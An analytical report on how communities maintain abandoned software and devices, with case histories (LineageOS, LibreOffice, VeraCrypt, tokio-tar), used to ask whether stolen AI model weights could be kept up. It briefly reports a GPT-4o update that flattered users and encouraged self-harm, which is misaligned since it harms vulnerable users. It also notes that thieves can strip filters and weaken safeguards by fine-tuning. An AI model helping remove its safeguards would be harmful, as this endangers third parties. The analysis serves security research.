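# How communities keep abandoned technology working, and whether stolen AI models could be kept up the same way

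## What orphaned technology is and what counts as keeping it up well

Orphaned technology is a product that people still use without its maker's support, either because that support has ended or because they have no access to it. Phones, computer programs, network routers and aircraft can all become orphaned. Many engineers and officials expect orphaned technology to become unreliable or unsafe over time because it lacks the maker's fixes and knowledge, a claim called *orphan failure*. *Community maintenance* is upkeep by users, volunteers or outside firms in place of the original maker. Cases where it has worked are evidence against orphan failure. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, because the developer of a stolen AI model will never service it for the thief.

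The Pixel 4a, a phone that Google released in August 2020, is a clear example. Google guaranteed updates for it until at least August 2023 and now lists it among the models that no longer get them, according to *Learn when you'll get software updates on Pixel phones*. But the phone still runs current software. LineageOS, a volunteer project that builds its own version of the Android operating system, has carried it from Android 11 to Android 16, according to the project's documentation page *Google Pixel 4a*. By October 2026, LineageOS listed the phone under its newest version, 24.0, with one named maintainer.

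MakeMusic developed the music-notation program Finale from 1988 until 2024, then stopped. Composers with years of scores in its file format must either keep the last version running or move to a rival program. The Spitfire, a British fighter of the Second World War, has also lost its maker. Supermarine was absorbed into larger companies decades ago, and private owners and specialist workshops keep the remaining airworthy planes flying.

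### Three ways to lose the maker's support

A maker can drop a product and stay in business, as Google did with the Pixel 4a. Volunteers are fairly well placed to maintain that phone because Google still repairs Android for its newer phones and publishes much of the repaired code, which they can adapt to the old one.

The company that makes a program can also go out of business. David Reitz, a systems administrator at the Coors Brewing Company who had several times inherited such programs, described his routine in Redmond Magazine's *Taking in Orphanware* (2007). He assessed the impact, froze the computing environment around the program, and looked for other people who could support it, including the company's former employees. In the longer term he planned to stop using the product. A closed company issues no new fixes, but some of the people who knew its product can still be hired.

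A thief never had a right to support. The maker is still in business and learns more about the product every month, but it sends its repairs to paying customers and would want the stolen copy to fail. This limits how well lessons from lawful owners apply to thieves. Owners of a Pixel 4a or a Spitfire can ask for help in public and hire the maker's former engineers under their own names, but a thief can't do either without risk.

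### Patches, upstreams, forks and binary blobs

Software doesn't wear out, but people discover faults that were in it all along, and the equipment around it changes. Support is the work of keeping up with both. *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a device at the boundary of a network, such as a router or firewall, as having lost support when the manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or updates it with patches, which are changes to a program that repair faults. Monitoring gets less attention than patching, but someone has to find a fault before anyone can patch it.

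Volunteers rarely do both jobs alone. LineageOS is built on the Android code that Google publishes, so Google is its *upstream*, the project or body that supplies a maintainer with fixes to a shared base. The project's *Changelog 31* (Inhishonor, 2026) reported that LineageOS developers had spent months moving their own changes onto two large Google releases, and that they would keep copying the fixes in Google's security bulletins into every LineageOS version they support.

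The arrangement saves the volunteers a great deal of work but makes them depend on Google's release schedule. Android Central's *LineageOS 23 brings Android 16 to over 100 devices despite Google's holdups* explains that Google now discloses only high-risk flaws each month and holds the others for quarterly releases, so LineageOS has to wait for many patches. LineageOS developers began work on version 24 after Google released Android 17 (Android Authority, 2026).

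A *fork* is an independently developed copy of a software project. Programmers can make one if the source code (the program's human-readable text) is public and the licence allows it. Some forks keep taking changes from the original project, called the upstream, as LineageOS does with Android. Others stop, either by choice or because the original project ends, and their developers must then find and fix faults in the whole code base themselves.

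A *binary blob* is software that its supplier releases only in machine-readable form, without the source code, so outsiders can run it but cannot readily repair it. Phones contain many, often to drive a particular chip. LineageOS's *Working with proprietary blobs* tells maintainers to list the blobs each device needs and extract them from a phone or a copy of its system software. Maintainers carry the blobs over unchanged, faults included, so an old phone can run this year's operating system with components that only their supplier could repair. The *Binary Blobs* document for Zephyr, an open-source operating system for small devices, forbids blobs to depend directly on Zephyr's own programming interfaces, because those interfaces may change and not every maintainer could alter a blob to match.

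### A counterexample is not a rate

Orphan failure can mean that every orphaned product fails, which one clear success, such as the Pixel 4a, would refute. It can also mean that orphaned products fail more often than supported ones. A single success is almost no evidence against this second claim, because it is compatible with 999 failures in a thousand or none. CISA and its partners made only the weaker kind of claim. They warned that unsupported devices pose significant risks because attackers exploit unpatched security flaws, and examples of well-kept phones don't contradict that warning, however many there are.

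The failure rate for orphaned technology is the number of failures divided by the number of products that lost support in the same period, whether or not anybody looked after them. That total is usually the harder number to find, because successes leave a website, a list of maintainers or an aircraft at an air show, while a product that nobody adopted leaves very little. LineageOS names maintainers for several hundred devices, but its list omits phones that no volunteer ever took on, so the list alone cannot yield a rate. Before counting, one also has to decide whether a product that its owners throw away when support ends counts as a failure or drops out of the sample.

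For one small family of phones, Google's Pixels, we can calculate what share of the abandoned models has a maintainer. Google names fourteen Pixel models that no longer get updates, from the original Pixel to the Pixel 5a. LineageOS lists at least one maintainer for each of them, with six models under version 24.0 and eight under the older 22.2. That rate is impressive, but Pixels had an unusual advantage because Google for years published more of their device-specific code than it does now. The rate is therefore weak evidence about cheap phones from makers who published less. One person is listed as a maintainer for ten of the fourteen models, and a listing shows only that somebody has taken a phone on, not that they keep it up well.

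A single fatal crash of a restored aircraft, or a single break-in through an old router, is also not enough to estimate how often such failures happen.

### Three tests of good upkeep

An orphaned technology is kept up well if it still works, somebody repairs newly found faults in reasonable time, and it causes harm no more often than supported equivalents do. This definition fits a phone, an aircraft and an AI model alike.

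Whether the technology still works is the easiest test to check, but it proves the least. Reitz's frozen environment passes by design, since a program keeps running as long as nothing around it changes. Freezing does not fix faults discovered later. CISA and its partners made the same distinction when they advised owners who cannot replace a device immediately to install the last supported version, which addresses vulnerabilities known up to the date of that update. A router running that version may pass traffic perfectly for years while the number of known ways to break into it grows.

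The fairest way to judge whether a repair time is "reasonable" under the repair test is to compare it with how long users of a supported equivalent wait for the same repair. For the Pixel 4a, that means comparing the day a fix reaches LineageOS users with the day it reaches owners of a Pixel 8, which Google promises to update for seven years. The wait should be measured from when the fault becomes known, not from when the volunteers start work on it. The comparison should also include faults that never get repaired, because an average over completed repairs alone makes a project that skips the difficult ones look better than it is.

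To pass the harm test, an orphaned technology has to be about as safe as a supported equivalent, not perfectly safe, since supported products fail too. The test needs a rate per unit of use for both, such as accidents per flight hour or break-ins per thousand devices per year. The two must also be similar enough to compare, so comparing a Spitfire at a weekend display with an airliner would show little. The fact sheet from CISA and its partners gives a sensible warning about unsupported devices but no incident rate for supported ones, so it doesn't establish how much worse the unsupported ones do. Harm to other people counts as well as harm to the owner. The agencies were mainly worried about intruders using an old device to get into the modern, supported systems behind it.

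A product can pass the harm test and still fail the repair test. An obscure product full of unrepaired security holes may suffer no more attacks than a supported one because attackers ignore it. This owes more to luck than to upkeep, and it can end as soon as an attacker takes an interest.

### What a thief of a frontier model gets

Training an AI model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, until the model's outputs are good. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that define the model's behaviour. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its researchers noted that outsiders had already obtained a leading model of the day at least once, and arguably twice.

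Model weights are attractive to thieves because they cost far less to use than to make. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, RAND wrote, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. It put the computing cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) for models of that period, and said a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, concluded that a weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability". The holder can run the model and fine-tune it (train it further on a modest set of new examples) without doing any research.

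So a stolen model would probably pass the first test from the start, if the hardware were available. Its weights are a little like a binary blob, because nobody can read them the way an engineer reads source code. But unlike an ordinary blob, they can be trained further, so an outsider can change how the model behaves without understanding why it behaved as it did before.

### What stays with the developer

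A thief who takes the weights and nothing else leaves behind most of what the developer uses to look after the model:

- Training data and training code. Without them, as Özcan and colleagues point out, nobody can reproduce the model from scratch. The data are the more replaceable of the two, because developers often collect them from public sources or buy them from commercial suppliers.
- Evaluation suites, the batteries of tests with which a developer checks whether a change has damaged something. Public tests exist, but they are a partial substitute. Özcan and colleagues warn that well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, the limits on its harmful use or behaviour, and that standard evaluations often miss it.
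- Usage monitoring. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse across all its customers. A thief sees only what happens on the thief's own machines.
- Outer filters, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. They are not part of the weights. Even where a developer releases filters alongside a model, anyone who holds the model can switch them off with trivial effort, according to Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.
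- Later corrections. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published for download and could not call back. Somebody who had stolen only the faulty GPT-4o would have had no earlier version to return to.
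- Staff knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues locate a developer's know-how in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

Know-how is the least secure item on the list. A thief can infer some of the developer's methods from the weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that an important technique can be compact enough to leak in a casual conversation. An informant inside the company might also give a thief part of the know-how, and a theft that included the developer's code as well as the weights would shorten the list further.

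The repair and harm tests compare a stolen model with its supported equivalent, the same model running on the developer's servers with the filters and monitoring switched on. The thief may use a different standard and consider a model that no longer refuses anything improved. Neglecting a phone mostly endangers its owner, but a model stripped of its safeguards can harm people who may never have heard of it, and harm to them also counts under the harm test.

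## Why people take over what a maker has dropped

The Pixel 4a still gets updates because a volunteer took over the work. There are several theories about why people do this, and researchers have surveyed a few hundred developers about their experience of abandoned software. Almost all of these surveys concern open-source software, whose code anyone may copy and change, so they are a better guide to programs than to phones or aircraft.

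### Theories of user maintenance

In *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), MIT economist Eric von Hippel pointed out that manufacturers gain from a product by selling it, while users gain by using it. Users therefore sometimes build or alter things that no manufacturer finds worth making. The most likely to do so are what he called *lead users*, who meet a need earlier than most of the market and would gain a lot from a solution. He also described knowledge of a need as "sticky", meaning hard to pass on, so the person with the problem is often well placed to solve it.

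A maker has less reason to support a product once sales stop, but its users have as much reason as before to keep it working. Von Hippel wrote mostly about people who invent things, though, and patching an old program is duller work. A lead user may also have moved on to something newer by the time the maker drops the product.

In his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), the programmer Eric Raymond described how many people can share the work, drawing on the early development of Linux, an operating system that volunteers had built together over the internet. The essay's best-known line, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", means that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will notice almost any fault quickly and somebody, often a different person, will find the repair obvious. Raymond also told programmers who lose interest in a program that their last duty is to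 hand it to a competent successor.

Software can have many users but few people checking its code. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of OpenSSL, encryption software that two-thirds of web servers used. A single developer maintained it, and hardly anybody else read the code, until a serious flaw called Heartbleed came to light in 2014.

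Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that local people managed together, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she argued that a shared resource can be protected from overuse without a private owner or state control. She identified eight design principles that the long-lived cases shared, including clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that users can help to change, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small.

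Software fits her theory only loosely, because copying a program doesn't wear it out the way too many animals can ruin a pasture. The maintainers' time runs short instead. Users who file requests and never help use up that time, so a volunteer group needs some rule about who answers them.

According to the computer scientist Zimmermann, in *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (2020), Linus Nyman and Juho Lindman called forking the most important tool for keeping open-source development going and argued that the right to fork affects how people govern a project even if nobody uses it. An owner who knows that contributors could leave with the code has a reason to treat them well, and if the owner disappears, the contributors still have the code.

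This insurance helps only if somebody does the work. In *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, Coelho and Valente (2017) looked at the forks of 104 failed projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Half of the projects had about 400 forks or more, but in three-quarters of them even the most popular fork had 13 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) or fewer. Most forks were probably made as backups or to prepare a change for the original project.

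### The chance that somebody volunteers

In a simple model, having more users makes it more likely that someone will maintain a product. Suppose a product has N users, and each independently takes on the upkeep with probability p. All of them decline with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If one user in a thousand would volunteer (p = 0.001), the chance of at least one volunteer is about 10% with 100 users, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with roughly 3,000. This chance depends almost entirely on the expected number of volunteers, which is the number of users N times p. A specialist tool with 100 users is therefore about as likely to have a volunteer as a general one with 1,000 if its users are ten times as likely to volunteer. The value 0.001 is only an illustration, since p would be hard to measure and must vary a great deal between products.

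The weakest part of the model is its assumption that users decide independently whether to volunteer. Users of the same product see the same news, and when a better rival appears, most of them lose interest together. Suppose that in half of all cases a rival appears and p drops to zero, while in the other half p is 0.002. The average p is still 0.001, but the chance of a volunteer among 1,000 users falls from 63% to 43%, and no number of users can raise it above 50%. Rivals appear often. Coelho and Valente found that 27 of the 104 failed projects they studied had lost out to a stronger competitor.

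People may also hold back because they expect somebody else to act. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann set out in 1985. Everybody gains b if one person does a job, and whoever does it loses c. Suppose all N people volunteer with the same probability, at which each does equally well by volunteering or waiting. The chance that nobody volunteers is then (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). When c is half of b, somebody volunteers 75% of the time in a group of two users, but only about 50% in a group of a thousand.

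*We Feel Like We're Winging It* (Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu, 2023) describes this dilemma among developers who could have written a guide to help others replace an abandoned program but had too many other demands on their time. The dilemma probably does not cancel the advantage of having many users. Zimmermann cites research in which packages with a large community of users were much less likely to go dormant. Real users also differ from one another more than those in Diekmann's model, and some would have done the repair anyway.

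Some maintainers are employees assigned to the work by a company that relies on the program. The company's decision has little to do with how many other people use it. This arrangement can be more dependable than volunteer work, but it can also end abruptly. One former maintainer told Coelho and Valente, "I was fired by the company that owns the project."

The model also leaves out what happens after somebody steps forward. If a volunteer has a 0.8 probability of staying each year, the chance that they stay five years is about 33%. With 1,000 users and p at 0.001, the chance that somebody comes forward and is still there five years later is about 21%, unless others join. Coelho and Valente followed two projects whose owners had handed them to new maintainers, and neither successor made more than minor changes. In five other projects, volunteers offered to help as core developers, but the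 owners either did not reply or did not accept.

### What the people who took over reported

Avelino and colleagues ran the survey closest to this question. They took 1,932 popular GitHub projects and identified each one's core developers, the smallest group whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. They counted a developer as gone if that person's last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. They then looked for takeovers, in which a new core developer arrived after all the old ones had left, and emailed 144 of the newcomers. Thirty-three replied.

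Most of them knew the risk when they took on the work. Of the 30 who answered a question about it, 18 had thought the project might end and another five had seen some signs of trouble. The most common motive, given by 17 of 32 people (53%), was that they used the project themselves. Eleven wanted to contribute to open source, five wanted to stop the project from ending, and about one in eight were paid for the work. One respondent, who was the project's only other contributor, felt like "the only person capable of keeping it alive".

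When asked what had helped, 12 of 29 respondents (41%) credited friendly and active owners or members. These may include owners who had since left, because in about half of the revived projects the new core developers had all contributed before the original ones departed. An owner's patience with a beginner can therefore matter after the owner has gone.

Lack of time was the most common barrier, named by seven of 27 people. Five had trouble getting access to the main repository, the official copy of the code. They could read and copy the code, but could not change the official copy without permission from an owner who was often absent. Four struggled to make changes without breaking things for existing users, and another four had met no barriers.

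All of these people had succeeded in reviving a project. The sample did not include those who tried and gave up, who may have had less time or less luck getting access. The figures describe what successful takeovers have in common, and the sample is too small to give precise percentages for maintainers in general.

Other surveys suggest that willingness is limited. Wattanakriengkrai, Treude and Kula (2024), in *Contributing Back to the Ecosystem*, surveyed 49 developers who use npm, the main registry of reusable JavaScript code packages. The developers were more likely to maintain their own packages than to contribute to other people's. In a 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a software security company, six in ten called themselves unpaid hobbyists and over a third had considered quitting, according to IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development*.

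### Why owners stop and what users do next

Coelho and Valente began with the 5,000 most popular projects on GitHub in September 2016 and picked out those that seemed inactive. They emailed 414 developers to ask why they had stopped, received 118 answers, and added 36 explanations that owners had published with their code. After removing projects that their owners considered finished or planned to revive, they had 104 failures:

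| Reason for failure | Projects |
|---|---|
| A competitor replaced it | 27 |
| Obsolete | 20 |
| Main contributor lacked time | 18 |
| Main contributor lost interest | 18 |
| Built on outdated technology | 14 |
| Hard to maintain | 7 |
| Conflict among developers | 3 |
| Legal problems | 2 |
| Bought by a company | 1 |

Some projects had more than one reason, so the numbers add up to 110. Many of these projects may not have needed rescuing. If a better competitor exists or nobody needs the program any more, letting it die is reasonable and does most users little harm. But a program whose maintainer ran out of time or interest may still be useful to others, so a new maintainer could do the most good there.

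Seventeen developers said that their project was complete. One had built theirs on Git and Unix utilities, which rarely change in ways that break other programs, and expected it to work for many years without updates. Avelino and colleagues were more doubtful, since even a program that needs no new features needs repairs when somebody finds a fault. Both can be right, because a small tool on a stable base may need almost no upkeep, while a program that handles data from strangers over the internet needs somebody to watch it.

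Users of abandoned technology have choices besides taking it over. Miller and colleagues sent 412 invitations and interviewed 33 developers whose projects depended on abandoned packages. The developers typically asked other users for advice, then switched to an alternative if the community had settled on one. Some copied the abandoned code into their own project or forked it. One team replaced an abandoned package because it worked only with version 2 of the Python programming language and kept them from moving to version 3.

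Few of the interviewees had run into concrete problems of this kind, and none reported a security vulnerability from an abandoned package. Seven had seen at least one case where abandonment had no meaningful effect. This is mild evidence against the idea that software becomes dangerous soon after its maintainer leaves. But the sample was small, and developers don't always know that their software contains a vulnerability. One interviewee who read the draft objected that abandonment is always a problem because users have to prepare for breakage.

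*Designing Abandabot*, a study based on interviews with 22 maintainers, found that the impact of an abandoned package depended on how deeply a project relied on it, whether alternatives existed, how important its function was, and outside pressures. These factors probably also affect how likely a user is to become a maintainer, since someone who can switch packages in an afternoon has little reason to take one over.

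The most common response when a maintainer leaves may be to do nothing. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) summarises research on widely used npm packages whose maintainers had left. Hundreds of thousands of projects depended directly on these packages, and most of these projects never removed or replaced them.

Yehudi, Goble and Jay (2023), in *Individual context-free online community health indicators*, followed 38 open-source projects, many of them scientific, from mid-2021 to mid-2022. When asked what would happen if they could no longer maintain their project, around half of the project leaders thought their community would keep it going, and only one or two expected to close it down. The researchers considered this very optimistic and suspected that people who care about a project's survival were more likely to join the study. The leaders'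 expectations are not far off for popular projects, since Avelino and colleagues found that 41% of those that lost all their core developers gained a new one.

### Organisations that adopt orphaned packages

Relying on a new volunteer each time a maintainer leaves is risky, partly because so many packages have only one maintainer. Zimmermann examined about 50,000 packages that at least two active projects with different owners depended on. A third belonged to an organisation with at least two public members, and only a third of the rest had a second person with access to the code. This implies that roughly 45% relied on one person, and Zimmermann thought his method was more likely to undercount such packages than to overcount them.

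Users of several programming languages, including Elm, have set up organisations to adopt these packages. Elm-community began in November 2015, after a new version of Elm came out and a widely used package needed a trivial change to work with it. Ryan Rempel had submitted the change, but the package's author had not replied for two months. Users could normally publish their own fork, but this package contained JavaScript code, so a fork needed special approval from Elm's core team. Rempel created an organisation on GitHub, forked the package into it and asked for approval on the same day.

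Six months later a member proposed that each package should have one principal maintainer, because shared responsibility had left requests unanswered. Other members could step in if the maintainer was slow, and replace them if they stayed silent for long. This resembles the rules Ostrom described, which users make and enforce themselves.

Handing over a package works best when the owner helps. The owner transfers the original repository to the organisation, several members hold administrator rights and the credentials to publish new versions, and users don't have to change anything. Vox Pupuli, which maintains modules for the server-management tool Puppet and had over 176 repositories in 2020, prefers this method. If it can't reach an owner, it accepts a fork. Sous Chefs, a similar group for the tool Chef, publishes such forks under the original name with the prefix "sc-", so users have to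 find the new version and switch to it.

Package registries have their own rules. CPAN, the archive for the Perl language, can give a package to a new volunteer after enough attempts to reach the old maintainer, and its guidance suggests waiting a year. CRAN, the archive for the R language, can formally declare a package orphaned, after which volunteers can ask to maintain it. MELPA, a package archive for the Emacs text editor, accepts forks only in "extreme circumstances".

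Caution about transfers is sensible because a new maintainer can send code to everyone who trusted the old one. In 2018 the author of event-stream, a popular npm package, gave control to a volunteer who then added code designed to steal cryptocurrency.

Vox Pupuli and Sous Chefs are open to almost any package a member wants to transfer, according to Zimmermann, while the group for the OCaml language takes only popular ones. Zimmermann and Falleri (2021), in *A grounded theory of Community Package Maintenance Organizations*, listed ten organisations as candidates for study, examined the public documents of four, and rarely found clear guidelines for choosing packages. The clearest came from the group for the D language, which asks whether a package has enough interested users, whether a similar, active package exists, and whether a competent member is available. Its founders wanted "one upstream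 repository instead of ten different forks containing the same fix". Another candidate, a working group for Node.js (software that runs JavaScript outside a browser), had not decided whether it would ever adopt packages, and the researchers dropped it from the study.

These groups don't always work well. ReasonML-community had no clear rules for adoption and took almost a year to host a fork of a very popular package after its author stopped responding. Zimmermann, who founded a similar group for the Coq proof assistant, wrote that researchers still needed to assess how such organisations affect the packages they adopt. His counts are from 2020, so they don't show how many of the groups are still active in 2026. Interest in the idea continues. IT Brew mentions EmeritOSS, an effort to help with abandoned code supported by Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard.

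### Seven conditions for good upkeep

The theories, surveys and case histories suggest seven conditions under which users can keep an abandoned technology working well. The list is provisional and meant for comparing cases, and some conditions have much better support than others.

1. Working materials. Maintainers need the code, designs or parts, and the means to distribute a repair. Nyman and Lindman's right to fork covers the code. The repository-access problems that Avelino and colleagues found show that a maintainer can have the code and still be stuck.
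2. Live upstream. Somebody still repairs the shared base, so that volunteers mostly adapt fixes instead of finding them all. None of the theories deals with this directly, and the surveys support it only indirectly, through the 14 failed projects built on outdated technology. The main reason to include it is LineageOS, which depends on Google's repairs to Android.
3. Enough able users. This comes from von Hippel, Raymond and the probability model. The word "able" matters, because OpenSSL had plenty of users and only one maintainer.
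4. Open cooperation. Maintainers can find one another, share repairs and agree on rules in public. Raymond's argument depends on this, Ostrom's cases show how rules can help, and 41% of the successful maintainers credited friendly owners or members.
5. Testable repairs. A maintainer can check cheaply whether a change worked and whether it broke anything else. Raymond's testers need to be able to recognise a fault. Coelho and Valente found automated testing and building in 27% of failed projects and 68% of the most popular ones. But only 41% of the least popular projects in their sample had it, so the gap may partly reflect popularity.
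6. Maintainers bear the cost of failure. People take more care with something they rely on themselves. Von Hippel's theory suggests this, and 53% of the people who revived projects were using them. Miller and colleagues also found that developers worried more about packages that run in their finished product than about those they use only for testing.
7. Outside check. Somebody other than the maintainer can inspect the work and refuse it. Ostrom's monitors are a partial source, although in her cases they were often the users themselves. The event-stream theft is an argument for such a check. Maintainers rarely mention it, and only one of the 29 people who told Avelino and colleagues what had helped them named code review. It can also slow a rescue, as Elm's approval process did.

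## Case histories of abandoned software and its forks

The seven conditions come mostly from theories and surveys. Case histories can test whether those conditions explain what happened to particular programs, and some of the seven cases below can be compared directly. For example, LibreOffice and Apache OpenOffice started from the same code, and TrueCrypt and its fork VeraCrypt had the same flaws at a time when only VeraCrypt still had a developer.

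Like the Pixel 4a example, a case history can show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens. This section includes event-stream and XZ Utils because in each case the volunteer who offered to help was an attacker, though most volunteers are not.

### LibreOffice and Apache OpenOffice

OpenOffice.org was a free office suite based on code Sun Microsystems published in 2000. Oracle bought Sun and gave the suite less support, according to heise's *Because of security vulnerabilities*. In September 2010 some members of its community founded the Document Foundation and started a fork, LibreOffice. In June 2011 Oracle gave OpenOffice to the Apache Software Foundation, a charity that hosts open-source projects.

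LibreOffice and Apache OpenOffice, the two successors to OpenOffice.org, both had the full source code, and Apache also had the familiar name. Apache OpenOffice had plenty of users too, with more than 225 million downloads recorded by the Apache Software Foundation by 2017. But Linux Pro Magazine's *End of OpenOffice?* reported that most of the developers had moved to LibreOffice. In 2016 Dennis Hamilton, then chair of the Apache project, warned its members that retirement was "a serious possibility".

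| | LibreOffice | Apache OpenOffice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 171 contributors to version 24.8 (2024) | 141 people with permission to change the code (2025) |
| New features | Two feature releases a year | None since April 2014 |
| Flaw that let documents load outside content without asking | Disclosed, with a fix, in May 2023 | Fixed in November 2025 |
| Flaw that could leak system settings | Disclosed, with a fix, in January 2025 | Fixed in November 2025 |

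The two headcounts measure different things. The Document Foundation counted people who had contributed to one release, while the July 2025 report to the Apache Software Foundation's board counted everyone allowed to make changes, whether or not they still did. The Apache project's management committee had gained no new members since January 2023. The project's recent changes that heise looked at were mostly typo corrections and small adjustments to translations.

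LibreOffice also relies mostly on paid contributors. By the Document Foundation's count, 49 of the 171 contributors worked for companies and other organisations, and they made 57% of the changes. Seven foundation employees made another 20%, and 115 volunteers made the remaining 23%. Much of the upkeep therefore comes from firms that sell services related to the program.

Apache had made twelve releases by OpenOffice's twentieth anniversary in 2020, according to the Apache Software Foundation. Version 4.1.15 followed on 22 December 2023, according to the foundation's board records, and the next release came almost 23 months later. LibreOffice had already reported two of the flaws which that later release fixed, and Apache OpenOffice's *CVE-2025-64401* and *CVE-2025-64407* give the matching LibreOffice catalogue numbers. Going by the date in *CVE-2025-64407* (Marchiori, 2025), OpenOffice users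 waited about 30 months longer than LibreOffice users for one repair and ten months longer for the other.

Two flaws are a small sample, and Apache rated both moderate and knew of no attacks that used them. But Apache OpenOffice was slow to fix at least one other flaw. Its security bulletin shows that version 4.1.15 fixed a flaw with a catalogue number from 2012.

Licences probably contributed to the delay. LibreOffice can use code from Apache, but Apache's rules bar code under LibreOffice's main licence from its releases. Apache's developers could therefore learn where a fault was from a published LibreOffice fix, but they still had to write their own.

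OpenOffice had outside oversight from Apache's board. In March 2025 the board's minutes recorded three security flaws that had been open for more than a year, and a member of Apache's security team confirmed this to heise. The board knew about the flaws but could not order volunteers to fix them. The LibreOffice developers publicly advised people to stop using OpenOffice. They are competitors, but OpenOffice's release record supports their main point.

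The Apache Software Foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the OpenOffice project still existed in April 2026 but sent the board no report. The delays are better evidence of decline than the missing report, since fifteen other projects also sent none, including the widely used Java tool Maven. OpenOffice still works, but it fails the repair test when compared with a close equivalent that anyone can download free.

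### TrueCrypt and VeraCrypt

TrueCrypt was a free disk encryption program written by anonymous developers. In May 2014 they replaced their website with a warning that the program might contain unfixed security problems, and released a last version that could decrypt existing disks but not encrypt new ones. They linked their decision to stop development to the end of Microsoft's support for Windows XP, and suggested that users move to BitLocker, Microsoft's encryption program.

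TrueCrypt's developers left the source code of the last full version, 7.1a, under a licence they had written. The licence allowed modified versions under another name, but the Open Source Initiative, which certifies open-source licences, had never approved it, and several Linux distributions refused to include the program. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who was helping to organise an audit of TrueCrypt, asked the developers for a more permissive licence. One of them replied that a fork would be a bad idea and that others should write a new program from scratch, though they could use the code as a reference.

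Mounir Idrassi, a French security specialist, had released a fork called VeraCrypt in June 2013, eleven months before TrueCrypt's developers abandoned it. He mainly wanted to make it harder for attackers to guess passwords, so TrueCrypt had a successor partly by luck. Idrassi put his own additions under the Apache licence, but the inherited code kept TrueCrypt's terms, which only the copyright holders can change, so VeraCrypt still has the licensing problem.

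The security firms iSEC Partners and NCC Group published the two parts of the TrueCrypt audit in April 2014 and April 2015. They found no sign of a deliberate back door, which was reassuring because nobody could question the program's authors. NCC Group reported four weaknesses in the cryptography, two of them serious, but thought they would cause trouble only in unusual circumstances.

In September 2015 James Forshaw, a researcher at Google, disclosed two flaws in the Windows version of TrueCrypt that the audits had missed. One could let a program with limited rights take full control of the computer. Idrassi fixed both in VeraCrypt that month. Nobody fixed them in TrueCrypt, so people who kept using it had a known security hole in their computers, even though the program still worked and its encryption remained sound.

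In October 2016 the French firm Quarkslab published an audit of VeraCrypt itself, which reported eight critical flaws, three medium ones and fifteen minor ones or remarks. Some were in code that Idrassi had added, including a new start-up program for encrypted computers. Others came from TrueCrypt and remained because fixing them would have meant rewriting large parts of the program. On the day the report came out, Idrassi released a version that fixed most of the important flaws.

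In 2020 Germany's federal office for information security published another review of VeraCrypt, by the Fraunhofer research institute. It found no substantial security flaw, but criticised the development process and the dependence on a single developer. Releases continued into 2025, eleven years after TrueCrypt stopped. VeraCrypt passes the repair test better than one might expect of a project that depends on one person, but it has little protection if he leaves. New versions since 2023 cannot open disks in TrueCrypt's format, which has caused problems for users who waited too long to switch.

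### tokio-tar

VeraCrypt's users had to choose the fork themselves. A component that other programs include automatically is harder to replace, because many of the people who depend on it have never heard of it. One example is tokio-tar, which lets programs written in Rust read tar archives (files that bundle other files together). It was a fork of the async-tar library and had over five million downloads. Its last update came on 15 July 2023, according to The Hacker News (2025).

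Meanwhile, the security company Edera maintained a newer fork. Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers, forked Edera's version in February 2025, according to registry data in Rust Digger's *astral-tokio-tar* (2025). On 21 August 2025, Edera found a serious flaw that all four libraries shared.

An archive can state a file's size in two places. When the two sizes disagreed, the libraries used the wrong one and could mistake the contents of a hidden inner archive for part of the outer archive. Edera's *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)* describes hypothetical attacks that use this flaw to overwrite files and run code on a programmer's computer.

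Edera wrote patches in a day, had them ready on 22 August and started telling maintainers. Neither tokio-tar nor async-tar had published a security contact, so Edera's staff had to track people down. Somebody from tokio-tar answered that day and received the patch, but the project never released it. The patches for Edera's and Astral's forks came out two months later, on 21 October, and the maintainer of async-tar wrote a patch too. In the official Rust advisory, *tokio-tar parses PAX extended headers incorrectly, allows file smuggling*, RustSec lists no repaired version and tells users to switch.

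tokio-tar failed the repair test even though its code was open, able programmers had found the fault and a tested repair existed. Nobody with the right to publish under that name did so. Edera contacted several projects that used the library, and apart from two, they did not reply. It also decided to retire its own fork so that users would have one obvious replacement, Astral's. That fork is not free of faults: Debian, a Linux distribution, lists another flaw from 2026 in how it reads the same kind of archive data.

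Repairs often fail to reach other copies of the same code. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used the tokio-tar flaw to illustrate the problem and studied 3,820 actively maintained forks of popular projects. Only 6.92% of the changes made in those forks appeared in a request to merge them into the original project, although the projects accepted 90% of the requests they received. The main obstacle therefore seems to be that developers rarely offer their changes. But many changes are useful only in the fork where they were made, so not all of the other 93% were missed opportunities.

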